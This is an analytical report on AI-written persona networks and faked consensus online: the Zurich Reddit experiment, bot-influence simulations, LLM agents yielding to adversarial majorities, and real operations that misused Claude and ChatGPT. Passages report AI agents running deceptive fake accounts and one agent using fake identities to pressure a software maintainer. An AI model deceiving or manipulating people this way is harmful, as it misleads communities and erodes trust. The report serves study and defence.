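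That case is too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, and only about 70 of those deltas can have come from the 478 posts in the analysis. The overall rate of 7.7 deltas per 100 comments is still 2.8 times the human baseline, but the calculation about busy and quiet threads shows that a gap this large could arise without any difference in skill.

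A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. The poster on teachers' pay gave one delta to the warning about resentment and another to the argument that all teachers deserve higher pay, but neither proves that the poster dropped the original proposal. Deltas are public, and awarding one is a courteous way to end an argument on a forum where posters invite others to change their minds. The researchers did not ask posters privately for their opinions or check a week later whether any change had lasted. They also did not measure the effect on silent readers like Omar, who far outnumber posters in most forums.

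Because the researchers did not vary the invented identities at random, nobody can tell how many of the deltas were due to the arguments rather than the biographies. A poster might concede a point about sexual violence to someone who claims to have survived it, but reject the same argument from anyone else. Human members can also lie about themselves, but few would invent a new past to suit each thread.

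Some of the other accounts in the experiment may also have been automated. Jaidka and Ahmed recount that forum members asked how the researchers could know they were not talking to other bots. A delta from an automated poster would not be evidence of human persuasion, and automated commenters may have contributed to the supposedly human baseline. The researchers had good reason to consider this possibility, since they report that no member ever raised the suspicion that their own accounts were using AI.

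Outside experts cannot settle these questions by redoing the analysis, because the public archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to. The researchers preregistered the study by filing a plan in advance, but it never went through peer review. The AI accounts probably earned deltas more often than most regular members did, but the multiple of three to six is not a reliable estimate of how much more persuasive AI is than people.

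### One AI comment per thread

The procedure produced one winning reply for each post. This is consistent with the archive, whose 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contain more than one. The higher total of 1,783 comments suggests that the archive may be incomplete. Even if all the missing comments were in those same threads, at most 268 threads could have had several AI comments, and in some of these a single account might have been answering follow-up questions.

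The Zurich study therefore used many personas but did not test faked agreement among them, because it placed only one in each of 1,515 discussions. The delta rates are evidence of how persuasive one AI-written comment can be when its author is free to invent an identity. They do not show whether a second persona who agreed would have made any difference, so they are not evidence for or against the multiple-source effect.

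Every direct reply on r/changemyview has to challenge the post, so posters usually face several people who agree that they are wrong, though often for different reasons. The AI comment added one more objection. The other objections may have helped it succeed, but the researchers did not vary how many other people replied.

Deltas per comment would also be a misleading measure of the effect of coordinated agreement. Suppose four personas gradually weaken a poster's confidence and the poster awards a delta to the fifth. All five contributed, but the count would show one success and four failures. The rate per comment would be 20%, the same as if five personas had each approached a different poster and one had succeeded. To test faked agreement on this forum, researchers would need to count the posters who changed their minds.

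### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it and that telling people an AI had written the comments would have made the study “unfeasible”. They said in a later comment that none of the AI's contributions had advocated harmful positions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

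The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April, after more than a month of correspondence. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they described it as “psychological manipulation”. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in many studies and was happy to help researchers who asked in advance. This team had not asked, and had manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

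The researchers' argument about feasibility best justifies not telling each poster in advance, because posters who knew that a comment was AI-written might have judged it differently. Archived posts could not have fully replaced the live experiment either, since nobody can observe whether a new comment would have changed the original poster's mind. But the argument does not explain why the team failed to consult the moderators, who could have refused or proposed conditions such as a ban on invented trauma. The moderators' permission would still not have amounted to consent from the members.

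In April 2024, a researcher at the university submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences as one of four proposed studies, the only one involving AI bots. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called this study “exceptionally challenging”. The committee recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, but did not mention these recommendations.

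The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it had no authority to block publication. In a passage the moderators quoted, the university also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study yielded “important insights” and the risks, including trauma, were “minimal”.

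Several outside experts disagreed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low-risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers have to inform participants of potential risks, even low ones. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

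By checking each comment, the researchers could catch an offensive argument but not the harm that Gilbert described. A rape survivor might not object to a sympathetic reply from someone who seemed to be another survivor until she learned that a program had written it. Assessing only the risks to individual participants can also miss damage to a community. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines require researchers to consult communities and not to impersonate people in such forums.

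Reddit suspended the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment “deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level” and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university said the researchers had made this decision “of their own accord”. The researchers also issued a fuller apology, expressing regret for the discomfort the study might have caused.

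Responsibility for the experiment remained in dispute. The university held the researchers responsible, saying that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study only afterwards, and that no university researchers or students were involved while it was running. When Swissinfo reported on the case, the university was still investigating internally and Reddit had not disclosed what it was demanding. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. The ethics committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit improved its automated detection and later introduced new verification measures.

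### Awards from one account at a time

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether praise from a person or a bot would influence Reddit users. The researchers began in April 2025, the month the moderators revealed the Zurich experiment, and had collected 2,442 observations by January 2026. They chose fairly inexperienced users who had just posted or commented on one of twelve forums about everyday advice or general knowledge, and excluded sensitive topics. Most of these users then received a symbolic award, a badge worth one dollar shown below the post or comment.

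The award came from one of two profiles, one that looked like an ordinary person's and one with the introduction “I'm a bot, beep boop”. A short private message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear logic, their emotional tone and empathy, their moral integrity, or that they had won a lottery. This made eight combinations, and a ninth group received nothing. Each group had 263 to 275 observations.

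None of the eight kinds of award led people to post more or write longer contributions over the next twelve hours. People who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote less in total (p = 0.009) than the group that received nothing. Among users who wrote enough for their language to be analysed, the bot's lottery winners also became less positive in tone. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the human-looking account than to the bot, which suggests that they noticed who had given the award.

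The evidence that the bot's lottery backfired is weak. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the large number of comparisons in their study, but they report uncorrected p-values. Correcting for just the eight comparisons between an award and no award on one outcome would require a p-value of about 0.006 for the strongest result, and none is that low. The evidence for one positive result is also weak. After the human-looking account praised someone's morals, that person's later contributions received more votes from other users, but the researchers acknowledge that this effect disappears under a stricter test.

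They also found larger benefits among recipients who had replied to the award. This comparison is biased because people who thank a stranger are probably more active anyway, and the researchers compared them with everyone in the group that received nothing.

Awards may still have an effect, even though the study found no increase in activity. Reddit users tend to post in bursts, which makes small effects hard to detect, and the researchers accept that nine groups may have been too many for their sample. An earlier experiment with anonymous awards on Reddit, with groups about three times as large, found that recipients contributed more. Reddit has since redesigned and commercialised its awards, so they may also mean less to users than they used to.

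Like the Zurich study, this experiment did not test coordinated agreement, but for different reasons. Each recipient got one award from one account, and only the recipient could see who had sent it and why. Other users saw a badge but no group of supporters. The messages praised the recipient without taking a side on any question, and the researchers measured later activity instead of opinion. The experiment therefore cannot show how five accounts endorsing one resident's argument for selling the pool might affect that resident or everyone who reads the thread.

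The result also does not conflict with the earlier experiment on fake upvotes, because that experiment measured how readers rated a comment, while Oda and colleagues measured the recipient's next contributions. An operator who buys likes for a post is mainly interested in its readers, and if the operator also controls the post's author, it does not matter whether the author goes on to write more.

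Oda and colleagues did not obtain informed consent either, and they deceived users with an account that looked human. Their university approved the design, and the risks were much lower than in the Zurich study, because the messages contained only mild praise and the researchers avoided sensitive subjects. They decided not to collect more data after finding no benefit to users, and planned to reveal the experiment in a public Reddit post when they published the study.

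They had considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to accompany each award, which would have let them study other readers. They dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and they feared a hostile reaction. The Zurich accounts apparently escaped suspicion, but they posted long arguments, each selected from sixteen attempts. Brief agreement may be harder to fake repeatedly, which would be a problem for the consultant, since several of his accounts exist mainly to support the others. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at writing short, varied expressions of support.

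## Simulations of coordinated accounts

The Zurich team put only one persona in each thread and still caused outrage. Researchers would have to place groups of two, five or twenty personas in hundreds of real forum discussions to measure how much the number matters, and they would deceive many more people. In a simulation, they can vary the number without deceiving anyone, move the accounts around the network, keep them active for a day or a year, and rerun the same simulated town with and without them.

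Simulated people change their minds or fall silent only according to a rule the researchers choose. If that rule gives every voice equal weight, twenty personas will have twenty times the effect of one, and the researchers will learn nothing from running the simulation. Simulations are most useful for finding the hard-to-foresee consequences of many people following a rule at once, as in Granovetter's model of riots, but even then the results are only as good as the rule.

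### Tipping the visible majority

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, turned the spiral of silence into a simulation of users in a network. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the rules of behaviour and set them out in detail:

1. Each agent is for or against something and never changes its opinion.
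2. Each agent has a fixed willingness to self-censor, which is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. In every round, the agent looks at which of its neighbours in the network are speaking. It subtracts the number of opponents from the number of supporters and divides by the total. The result is the opinion climate, which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in support). If every neighbour is silent, the climate is 0.
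4. The agent adds the climate to a running score, s, which cannot fall below zero. Its confidence is 2 / (1 + e^−s) − 1, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes less when the score is already high.
5. The agent speaks if its confidence is greater than its willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

Suppose Priya has a score of 2, which gives her a confidence of 0.76, and a willingness to self-censor of 0.5. She hears one ally and five of the consultant's accounts, so the climate is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. Her confidence drops to 0.58 after one round and 0.32 after two, when she stops posting. Her ally now hears one fewer supporter and may go quiet next. In this model, a bot is an agent that never stops posting.

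In Ross and colleagues' simulations, one opinion usually came to dominate what agents said in public, and 60–70% of the time the best-connected agent determined which one. When the population was highly polarised, bots making up as little as 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely connected it was.

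On a forum with 200 active residents, 2–4% would be four to eight accounts, while the face-naming experiment's tipping point of a quarter implied 67. The figures differ so much because the experiment's confederates had to overturn a convention that everyone already followed, whereas the bots only had to break a near-tie. "Two out of three" is also a smaller effect than it sounds, because two equal sides should each win about half the time without bots. If tipping the climate means that the bots' side wins, the bots raised its chances from about 50% to 67%.

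When Cabrera and colleagues varied the starting split of opinion in a network of 1,000 agents, a minority of less than about 30% ended up almost entirely silent. A handful of bots would probably struggle to prevent this. A dense network produced a stronger spiral of silence, while one divided into many small, loosely linked communities left more places where a minority opinion could survive. Cabrera and colleagues also reproduced some of the original results to check their program, but only results without bots, so they did not check the 2–4% figure.

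The third rule largely determines how much each persona adds. If a resident hears five real neighbours on each side, one opposing persona moves the climate from 0 to −0.09, five move it to −0.33 and twenty to −0.67. Each added persona has less effect because of the division in the formula, which is not based on observations of people. For a resident with no ally who is speaking, a single opponent produces a climate of −1, and adding fifty more does not change it. Asch found nearly the opposite, since one opponent had little effect on his students and three had a large effect.

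Opinions never change in this model, so it only describes who speaks. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) describes related models in which private opinions can also change. In one of them, agents came to agree in private while their public positions remained divided, because outdated statements hid the agreement. A councillor reading that forum would wrongly conclude that the participants still disagreed.

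### Flooding the feed

Filippo Menczer of Indiana University wrote in an essay republished by Salon that he and his colleagues had simulated swarms using different tactics against an online community, and that infiltration was “by far the most effective”. He does not name the study, but his description fits the model in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), which the group later revised under a new title.

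Each simulated user in that model has a news feed of limited length. At each step, a user either posts something new or reshares an item from the feed, choosing more appealing items more often. Each item also has a quality that users cannot see, which represents properties such as truth or originality. In posts by people, appeal matches quality. Posts by bots have a quality of zero but are at least as appealing as other posts.

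Lou and colleagues compared three tactics. The first, infiltration, is measured by a number between 0 and 1 that sets how likely people are to follow the bots. At 0 nobody follows any bots, so they are harmless, and at 1 everyone follows all of them. The second is to make the bots' posts more appealing, and the third is to seek followers among users who have many followers.

In networks of 10,000 accounts, the average quality of what people shared dropped abruptly once they followed about 1% of the bots. Beyond that point, making the bots' posts more appealing made little difference. Targeting popular users did slightly more harm than random targeting when infiltration was low, but less when it was high. At high infiltration, the bots' posts piled up in popular users' limited feeds, and some less popular users saw relatively few of them.

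Lou and colleagues' 1% is the share of all the bots that a typical person follows, while Ross and colleagues' 2–4% is a share of all the accounts in the network, so the two figures are not comparable. If an operator ran 1,000 bots, Lou and colleagues' threshold would be ten bots per person, which is a lot for one person to follow.

The researchers checked the model against data from Facebook and Twitter, where true and false stories had reached similar levels of popularity. The model reproduced this pattern only when it included bots. It also matched an observation that people's sharing of low-credibility articles grew faster than bots' sharing. These comparisons are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that bots caused the similar popularity, because the model can also fit a different finding. With other settings, it makes low-quality posts more popular than good ones, which agrees with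 another set of Twitter data. The researchers had also retracted an earlier paper, in which they tried to explain the Facebook pattern by information overload and limited attention, after finding an error in the analysis.

The larger problem for studying synthetic consensus is that these simulated users have no opinions. They reshare content, so the model measures reach and the quality of what circulates. If the consultant filled the forum with accurate posts about heating costs, the model could not measure the harm of having five fake residents post them. Menczer also writes that a swarm can create the illusion of broad agreement once it has infiltrated a group. This is a reasonable inference from research on social proof, but the 2019 model does not test it.

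When simulated users have beliefs, a bot can have more influence by posting less and having fewer contacts, the reverse of what models without beliefs suggest to an operator. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) simulates users who each hold several beliefs and adopt one from a neighbour with a probability equal to how similar the two already are, then adds a single bot with fixed beliefs. When the bot had many contacts and posted often, it drew those contacts so far towards its own beliefs that they no longer influenced their friends. A less active bot with fewer contacts changed people slowly enough that they stayed similar to their friends and passed its beliefs on. The very active bot also kept fewer of its direct contacts, who tended to drop its beliefs when nobody around them shared them.

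The consultant should get as many residents as possible to follow his accounts if Lou and colleagues' rule is right, but under Keijzer and Mäs's rule he might do better to have Anne befriend a few people and hold back. Both rules are plausible, and further simulation can't show which one describes the town's residents.

### Audiences made of language models

Newer simulations use language models to write posts and react to other posts. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulated social platform on which a complete influence campaign can take place, from audience research to final evaluation. Three of the researchers also worked on the *Science* article about AI swarms.

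Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 campaign accounts, and a manager program that sent the campaign accounts private guidance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same population without the campaign accounts or the manager. They repeated each pair of runs 13 times. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude.

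When a civilian came across a post, a language model acting as judge rated how relevant and persuasive it was and which way it pointed. A fixed formula then determined how far the civilian's score moved:

movement = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

Compared with the runs without a campaign, trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. These shifts are 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale. About half the civilians had some recorded contact with a campaign account.

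The p-values are below 0.001, but they only show that the program behaves consistently when rerun. The experiments established that the system can run a campaign of this size and trace each change in a civilian's score to particular posts. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, and that any such claim would require calibration against real observations.

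The formula also has no term for agreement. The repetition weight reduces the effect of seeing the same post again, but not the effect of a new post, whoever wrote it. Five posts by five accounts therefore move a civilian as far as five equally persuasive posts by one equally trusted account. This rule would not produce a multiple-source effect, so the lifts of 0.13 and 0.34 are not evidence of one.

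The experiments also don't show how the effect changes with the number of accounts, because the main runs all used one campaign account for every ten civilians. A larger run with 100,000 civilians, which tested capacity, used the same ratio. In the strongest result, each persona produced an average of about 3.4 points of total movement, spread over all the civilians. The researchers could isolate the effect of coordination by comparing the campaign with 1,000 accounts that post the same amount of material without guidance from the manager.

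*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), also from August, let language models determine opinion change directly. The researchers placed AI agents in five networks of 18 to 42 members, with connections copied from real Twitter users. Over ten rounds, either one persuader argued for a policy or two argued opposite sides. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents a seven-point question about the policy and used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer to calculate a belief between 0 and 1. They did 4,400 runs, using 55 policy statements and four models from OpenAI and Google.

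In the four sparser networks, 69–83% of agents moved at least 0.10 towards a lone persuader, depending on the model, compared with 22–52% in the densest network. When there were two persuaders, agents in the dense network moved towards the first persuader more often (49–68%) than those in the sparser ones (37–55%). Density strengthened the spiral of silence in Ross and colleagues' model, so the effect of density again depends on the rule. However, the comparison includes only one dense network, and the researchers set each agent's starting belief according to its position relative to the persuaders. Differences in starting beliefs may explain some of the result.

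In the runs with two persuaders, seeing a persuader's own posts predicted opinion change more strongly than seeing other agents pass the position on. The "cascades" in the title are this spread through other agents, which would take no extra work from an operator. The agents rarely mentioned that their position had changed, so an observer who read only their posts would have missed much of the shift in opinion. But no run had more than one persuader on a side, so the experiment did not test faked agreement.

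When two persuaders competed, the agents' beliefs ended up close to the answer the same model gives when asked about the policy with no context. A town's residents do not share a default opinion in this way. This is a reason for caution about simulated audiences in general, because when one model plays everyone, ten thousand simulated civilians may behave more like variations of a single respondent than like ten thousand different people.

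### Whether AI agents conform as people do

Researchers could use AI agents to map how influence changes with the number of voices if the agents responded to group pressure roughly as people do. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment modelled on Asch's. One agent answered a question with a known correct answer after reading the answers and reasons of five other agents. Between zero and five of them were adversaries told to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools.

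Most models lost little accuracy against one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed with three and kept falling with four and five. One model, Gemma 3 12B, was right less than 10% of the time against five. The accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, declined steadily from the first adversary. The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, but an agent using a model built for step-by-step reasoning was susceptible too.

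Three was also the critical number in Asch's experiments, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Asch's three opponents were unanimous, while in Ko and colleagues' experiment each additional adversary replaced an honest agent, so the wrong answer gained a majority at three. The agents appear to have sided with the majority. In groups of nine agents, the collapse might have come at five, whereas Asch's result suggests that three opponents would still have been enough for people who had no ally.

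The agents also responded to dissent differently from Asch's students. A single ally greatly reduced the students' errors, even though the majority still far outnumbered the pair. An agent facing three adversaries had two honest peers, who would often have given the correct answer and a reason for it, but its accuracy still collapsed. For a person, an ally shows that disagreeing is possible and makes it less embarrassing. An agent told to combine five opinions, presented in random order, has no audience to worry about. If simulated residents don't respond to an ally as people do, a simulation of the pool thread would underestimate how much Priya protects other doubters.

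Clear evidence also changed the pattern. On questions about social bias, agents with too little information to draw a conclusion resisted one or two adversaries, then gave way quickly once adversaries were the majority. When the text contained the answer, their accuracy began to fall with the first adversary, though less steeply overall. Campbell and Fairey's students showed roughly the reverse pattern, in that the first person influenced them most when they could not see the dots well. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the results don't support treating AI agents and people as interchangeable here.

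Some of Ko and colleagues' other results do resemble human behaviour. A single adversary did more damage with a long argument than with one sentence, and more capable adversaries did more damage. In several tasks, though, agents running on a Qwen model were misled more by a larger Qwen model than by GPT-4o. Agents may be more easily persuaded by models closely related to their own. This matters for IO Factory, which used one model, Gemma 4, to write the campaign's posts, play the civilians and judge how persuasive the posts were. Such a judge could overrate the campaign without anyone noticing, because the comparison runs use the same judge.

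Researchers can check whether simulated audiences are trustworthy by giving them experiments whose results in people are already known. Harkins and Petty's studies of multiple speakers and Asch's test with an ally would be good first tests. IO Factory's formula could not reproduce Harkins and Petty's results without changes.

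## What is known about AI persona networks in use

In a real operation nobody has to guess at a rule for how readers respond, because actual people read the posts. But investigators rarely learn how those people responded. To show that a persona network swayed anyone by faking agreement, they would have to establish five things:

1. One operator controlled the accounts.
2. AI ran the accounts, or at least wrote their posts.
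3. The accounts supported one another, so that readers saw what looked like several people agreeing.
4. Real people saw them.
5. Opinions or decisions changed as a result.

A platform can often use its own login records to show that the same operator runs a group of accounts. Showing that the network changed people's opinions requires knowing what readers would have thought without it, and almost no published case has evidence close to that.

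### Operations before 2025

The best evidence on whether persona networks change opinions comes from an operation that predates usable language models. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency paid staff in St Petersburg to pose as Americans on social media. In a study published in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts that had reached their feeds. They found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposure. The most exposed users tended to be strong Republicans already, and posts from news outlets and politicians far outnumbered the agency's. The study found no detectable relationship between exposure to the agency's posts and changes in users' attitudes or voting.

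That result is stronger evidence against a large effect on these users than against a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of 750 would often miss a difference of less than about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Eady and colleagues could detect smaller differences because they surveyed the same people repeatedly, but they could still have missed a shift of a fraction of a point. They also studied only Twitter.

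Networks using language models appeared in 2023. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes fox8, a network of over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that posted text from ChatGPT. The accounts simulated mutual support by replying to and retweeting one another, but they used it to promote dubious cryptocurrency and news websites. Nobody measured whether readers believed the accounts belonged to many independent people.

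In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used in an “AI-enhanced” bot farm. The FBI and partner agencies said in an advisory that Meliorator, the software behind the accounts, could create personas in bulk and have them repeat one another's disinformation. This description does not show how often the accounts did so or whether any American noticed.

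### Whether AI ran the accounts

Meta now finds AI in nearly every influence network it removes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The label "AI-enabled" therefore barely distinguishes one operation from another. A more informative distinction is whether a model only wrote posts or also decided what the accounts did.

The two public descriptions of one Iranian network disagree about how much of it AI ran. Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts in August 2026 and said that their operators had posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and had used AI for some of the content, including memes. A month later, The New York Times cited unnamed American officials and security researchers who said that AI agents built on freely available Chinese models had opened the accounts themselves and filled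 them with posts. That report appears in The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* treats the two descriptions as referring to the same campaign.

Both versions could be true. Meta sees what accounts do on its platforms and may not see the software on the operators' computers, which intelligence agencies sometimes can see. But the officials have published nothing for outsiders to check, so autonomous operation remains an allegation in this case, although the use of AI-made content is established.

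The clearest case of AI agents running accounts is that of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that bought about 10,000 social media accounts and let agents use roughly 1,000 of them to argue about Israel's election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, acknowledged this in ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*. He said the model had chosen the topics and wording without direct human involvement. Sellek calls the project defensive research and concedes that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta regards it as an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms and says its automated systems removed most of them.

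IntelEye's accounts did not fake a consensus, however. Some posted in support of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others against him.

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic exposed a service that used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' posts and helped decide when they should act, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*.

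Evidence also comes from commercial suppliers such as Doublespeed, a start-up that offers to coordinate actions on thousands of accounts. 404 Media reported in December 2025 that a hacker had gained control of the company's 1,100 phones and obtained a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products. The service therefore exists, but there is no evidence that it has been used for political work.

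In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that describe a system for profiling people and producing tailored propaganda through realistic personas. The documents refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and to profiles of members of the United States Congress. There is little proof that the system has been used, and the documents don't establish that GoLaxy ever ran personas against Americans. GoLaxy also has an incentive to exaggerate what its product can do, because it is trying to win government contracts.

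### Whether the personas backed one another up

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude between late 2025 and August 2026, and several of them faked agreement.

A small operation in Kenya is the plainest example. Its operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets thanked a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude varied the tweets. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands.

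A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran a more elaborate network of about 70 invented local news sites, a matching X account for each, and over 250 further X accounts that commented on and shared their stories. A reader might see what looked like an independent newsroom and an interested public, when the agency was behind both. It sold this service to anyone who paid, and rewrote the same article with opposite political slants for different audiences. The coordination was obvious. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

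An operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates funded about 300 fake influencer accounts to campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In internal reports, the operator called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". Apparent independence also made several speakers more persuasive than one in Harkins and Petty's experiments. But in June 2026, accounts in the campaign posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag, which reveals their coordination to anyone who compares the posts.

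In Malaysia, the faked support consisted largely of inflated numbers, such as view counts. A company in Istanbul used Claude to build a control panel for over 1,000 fake X accounts, with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The company's dashboard showed figures in the millions for another official, but Anthropic could not verify them.

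OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case of invented witnesses. From late 2025, a set of X accounts with few or no followers each claimed that their ChatGPT data had been stolen and that their lives had suffered. OpenAI says the claims are false and links the accounts to a Chinese network that used ChatGPT for other posts. It also says its models did not write the stolen-data stories, so the case is good evidence of faked agreement but not of AI authorship.

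Operators can also use personas that appear to agree with each other to influence one prominent person. In the same report, OpenAI describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, and wrote to a YouTuber encouraging him to criticise the United States. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

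None of these investigations measured the multiple-source effect, and no operator is known to have tested for it.

### The Chinese accounts and the data centres

In late August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 bot accounts of suspected Chinese origin. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centres, arguing for example that ordinary households were subsidising wealthy technology companies through their electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

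This evidence of Chinese control is only X's own statement. X may have good reasons for its conclusion, since it holds login data that nobody else can see, but it has not published those reasons. X also did not say that AI wrote the posts or ran the accounts.

OpenAI had made a similar but better supported claim two months earlier. It banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and it found that likely inauthentic accounts had posted this material on X. AI involvement is much clearer in this case because OpenAI could match its model's output to the posts. OpenAI traced the activity to China because the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through services that hide a user's location, and uploaded work reports. It concluded that they were likely staff at a private company working for provincial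 government clients. The language of the prompts is weak evidence by itself, since people write Simplified Chinese in many countries. The work reports are stronger evidence, but OpenAI has described them without publishing them in full.

X's discovery resembles OpenAI's but does not necessarily confirm it, because the similarities do not show that the accounts were the same. Both companies refer to manipulation of “a legitimate debate about American AI”, which suggests that X had read OpenAI's report. The themes also match, but similar arguments about electricity bills would appear in any two samples of posts against data centres, because real opponents make them constantly.

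Both accusers also have a stake in data centres. OpenAI depends on new ones, and X's owner builds them to train its own models. This doesn't make the accusations false, and OpenAI itself says that the operation does not appear to have shifted public opinion. But people could misread X's announcement as saying that 200,000 Chinese bots oppose data centres, and then dismiss residents like Priya, who really do object, as fakes. TechRadar reported that Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese psychological operation.

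### How far the posts travelled

Investigators usually rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. An operation in Category One stays within one community on one platform. An operation moves up the scale as it spreads to more platforms, then to established media, and eventually to public figures and policy. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed the material.

Anthropic rates eight of the nine operations it describes. The Kenyan tweets are in Category One. The French and Malaysian networks and an Iranian opposition campaign are in Category Two, and three other operations are in Category Three. The only operation in Category Four broadcast through a Central African Republic radio station that already had listeners. OpenAI placed the Chinese campaign involving stories about stolen data in Category One.

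The Iranian meme accounts did better than most. Roughly 79,400 Instagram accounts followed at least one of them, and Meta described their reach as “moderate” and their engagement as “meaningful but limited”. This is decent evidence of an audience, although Meta has not said how many followers were real people or whether they came for anything beyond the humor. The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none accepted.

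Since late 2024, Russia's long-running Doppelganger campaign has favoured volume over building personas, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). But Meta typically blocks the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. Its operators have recently started more varied campaigns alongside it.

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, predicted much of this pattern. He said in Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more material and translate it better but does not solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way.

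OpenAI exposed two influence operations on 8 October 2026. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, its report, names the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that labels on Instagram and X placed one supposed American freelancer in Iran and West Asia.

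The same operators also generated political comments in bulk, and OpenAI found little evidence that these drew much engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The contrast with the group's published articles is suggestive because the group used the same AI system for both, but the articles also had the advantage of an outlet's existing readership.

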